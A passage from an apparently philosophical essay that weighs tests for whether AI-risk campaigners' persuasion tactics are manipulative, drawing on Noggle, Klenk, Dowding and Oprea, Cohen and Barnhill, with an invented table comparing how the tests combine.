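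Noggle once avoided this problem by using the campaigner's own standards. In his definition, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines, people manipulate others if they intentionally move them away from norms that the influencers themselves endorse. An advocate who thinks that everyone should be alarmed then isn't manipulating anyone by alarming them, and the critic can accept this without changing the forecast. But Werner argues that such an account must depend on whether the influencer's ideals are valid. Otherwise, a campaigner who believes that good citizens ought to live in constant dread of AI could terrify people for years without manipulating them. Ruling this out means judging how much dread is reasonable, which brings back the dispute about the danger.

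The critic also has to find out what the campaigner's standards are, and Klenk and Dowding both require similar access to the campaigner's mind. Conduct provides some evidence. Dowding and Oprea point out that Fox News commentators attacked vaccine mandates almost daily while the company required its unvaccinated staff to take a daily test. This suggests that the commentators didn't accept the reasons they were giving. But conduct can be ambiguous. A researcher who warns of extinction and goes on building AI may be insincere, or may think that less careful people would build it anyway.

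Klenk's question is easier to answer from a group's records. Suppose a group tests the playground photograph with strong evidence and with flimsy evidence, and finds that it adds as many signatures with one as with the other. If the group keeps the photograph after seeing this result, it has shown that it doesn't much care whether the photograph leads anyone to a reason. A group that never ran the experiment leaves no such record.

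The willingness condition raises the same problem, but campaigners can solve it by publishing their methods, whereas an advocate has no comparable way to prove that she is really afraid. The effectiveness condition doesn't depend on the campaigner's mind.

The symmetric-weapons test can also be applied without first agreeing about AI. An experimenter can attach a tactic to true and false claims about a settled subject, such as whether a well-studied medicine works, and compare the results. The test's weakness is that it counts so much innocent rhetoric as manipulation.

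Unlike critics, campaigners judging their own tactics can usually say whether they believe the arguments they use, though some will have talked themselves into believing them. A volunteer chapter that could never recruit thousands of people for an experiment can discuss Klenk's and Dowding's questions at its next meeting, at no cost.

### Using the tests together

It is tempting to run every test and condemn whatever fails one of them. An invented example illustrates the trouble with this. Take 100 tactics, half of them manipulative. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 35 of the 50 manipulative tactics fail the publicity test and so do 10 of the 50 innocent ones. Now add the symmetric-weapons test:

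| Rule | Manipulative tactics condemned | Innocent tactics condemned | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the publicity test | 35 | 10 | 78% |
| Fails either test | 47 | 34 | 58% |
| Fails both tests | 33 | 6 | 85% |

Under the "either" rule, critics catch nearly all the manipulation but accuse most of the innocent campaigners. Under the "both" rule they make fewer false accusations, but they miss 17 of the 50 manipulative tactics, including most of the guilt trips and nagging, because those pass the publicity test.

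The publicity test works better as a first screen, followed by different questions for tactics that fail and tactics that pass. If a tactic fails, the critic asks why people changed their minds, as Luban suggests, and applies Noggle's question only to undisputed facts. The critic would then condemn the clock, because visitors had a false belief about the deadline, and clear the secret date, because reporters had made no mistake.

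If a tactic passes, the critic looks for pressure. The symmetric-weapons test can identify possible cases, such as the poster, but it is too crude to show that they are manipulative. The critic then asks whether the people who gave in had done anything to deserve the guilt, or had any reason to comply apart from making the pressure stop. For the photograph, the critic still has to ask whether the group is really afraid and whether it cares if people read the evidence. If the group can answer yes to both, the critic's objection is to its forecast.

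Dowding and Oprea use disclosure in the opposite order. They first use two conditions to decide whether an influence is manipulative, then a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative it is. This order suits campaigners, who can start with what they know about themselves, but it is less useful to outsiders, who would have to guess the campaigner's beliefs before measuring anything.

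Cohen could reply that no sequence of tests will find the line because there isn't one. If manipulation is a cluster of features, the tests give different results because they detect different features, and each test is at best a guide. The publicity test mostly detects a lack of transparency, which is one of the six features. The guilt trip passes because it is transparent, even though it exploits a weakness and has an effect the father doesn't want.

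This reply explains the disagreements well, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do about the poster. Cohen gives no threshold, and an advocate can always give more weight to transparency while a critic gives more to the father's weakness. Anne Barnhill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that for many practical purposes people need not agree on a definition of manipulation. They can identify the feature that prompted the accusation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. "Your clock restarts every night" is a better complaint than "You are manipulating people", because the group can't answer it by arguing about what manipulation means.
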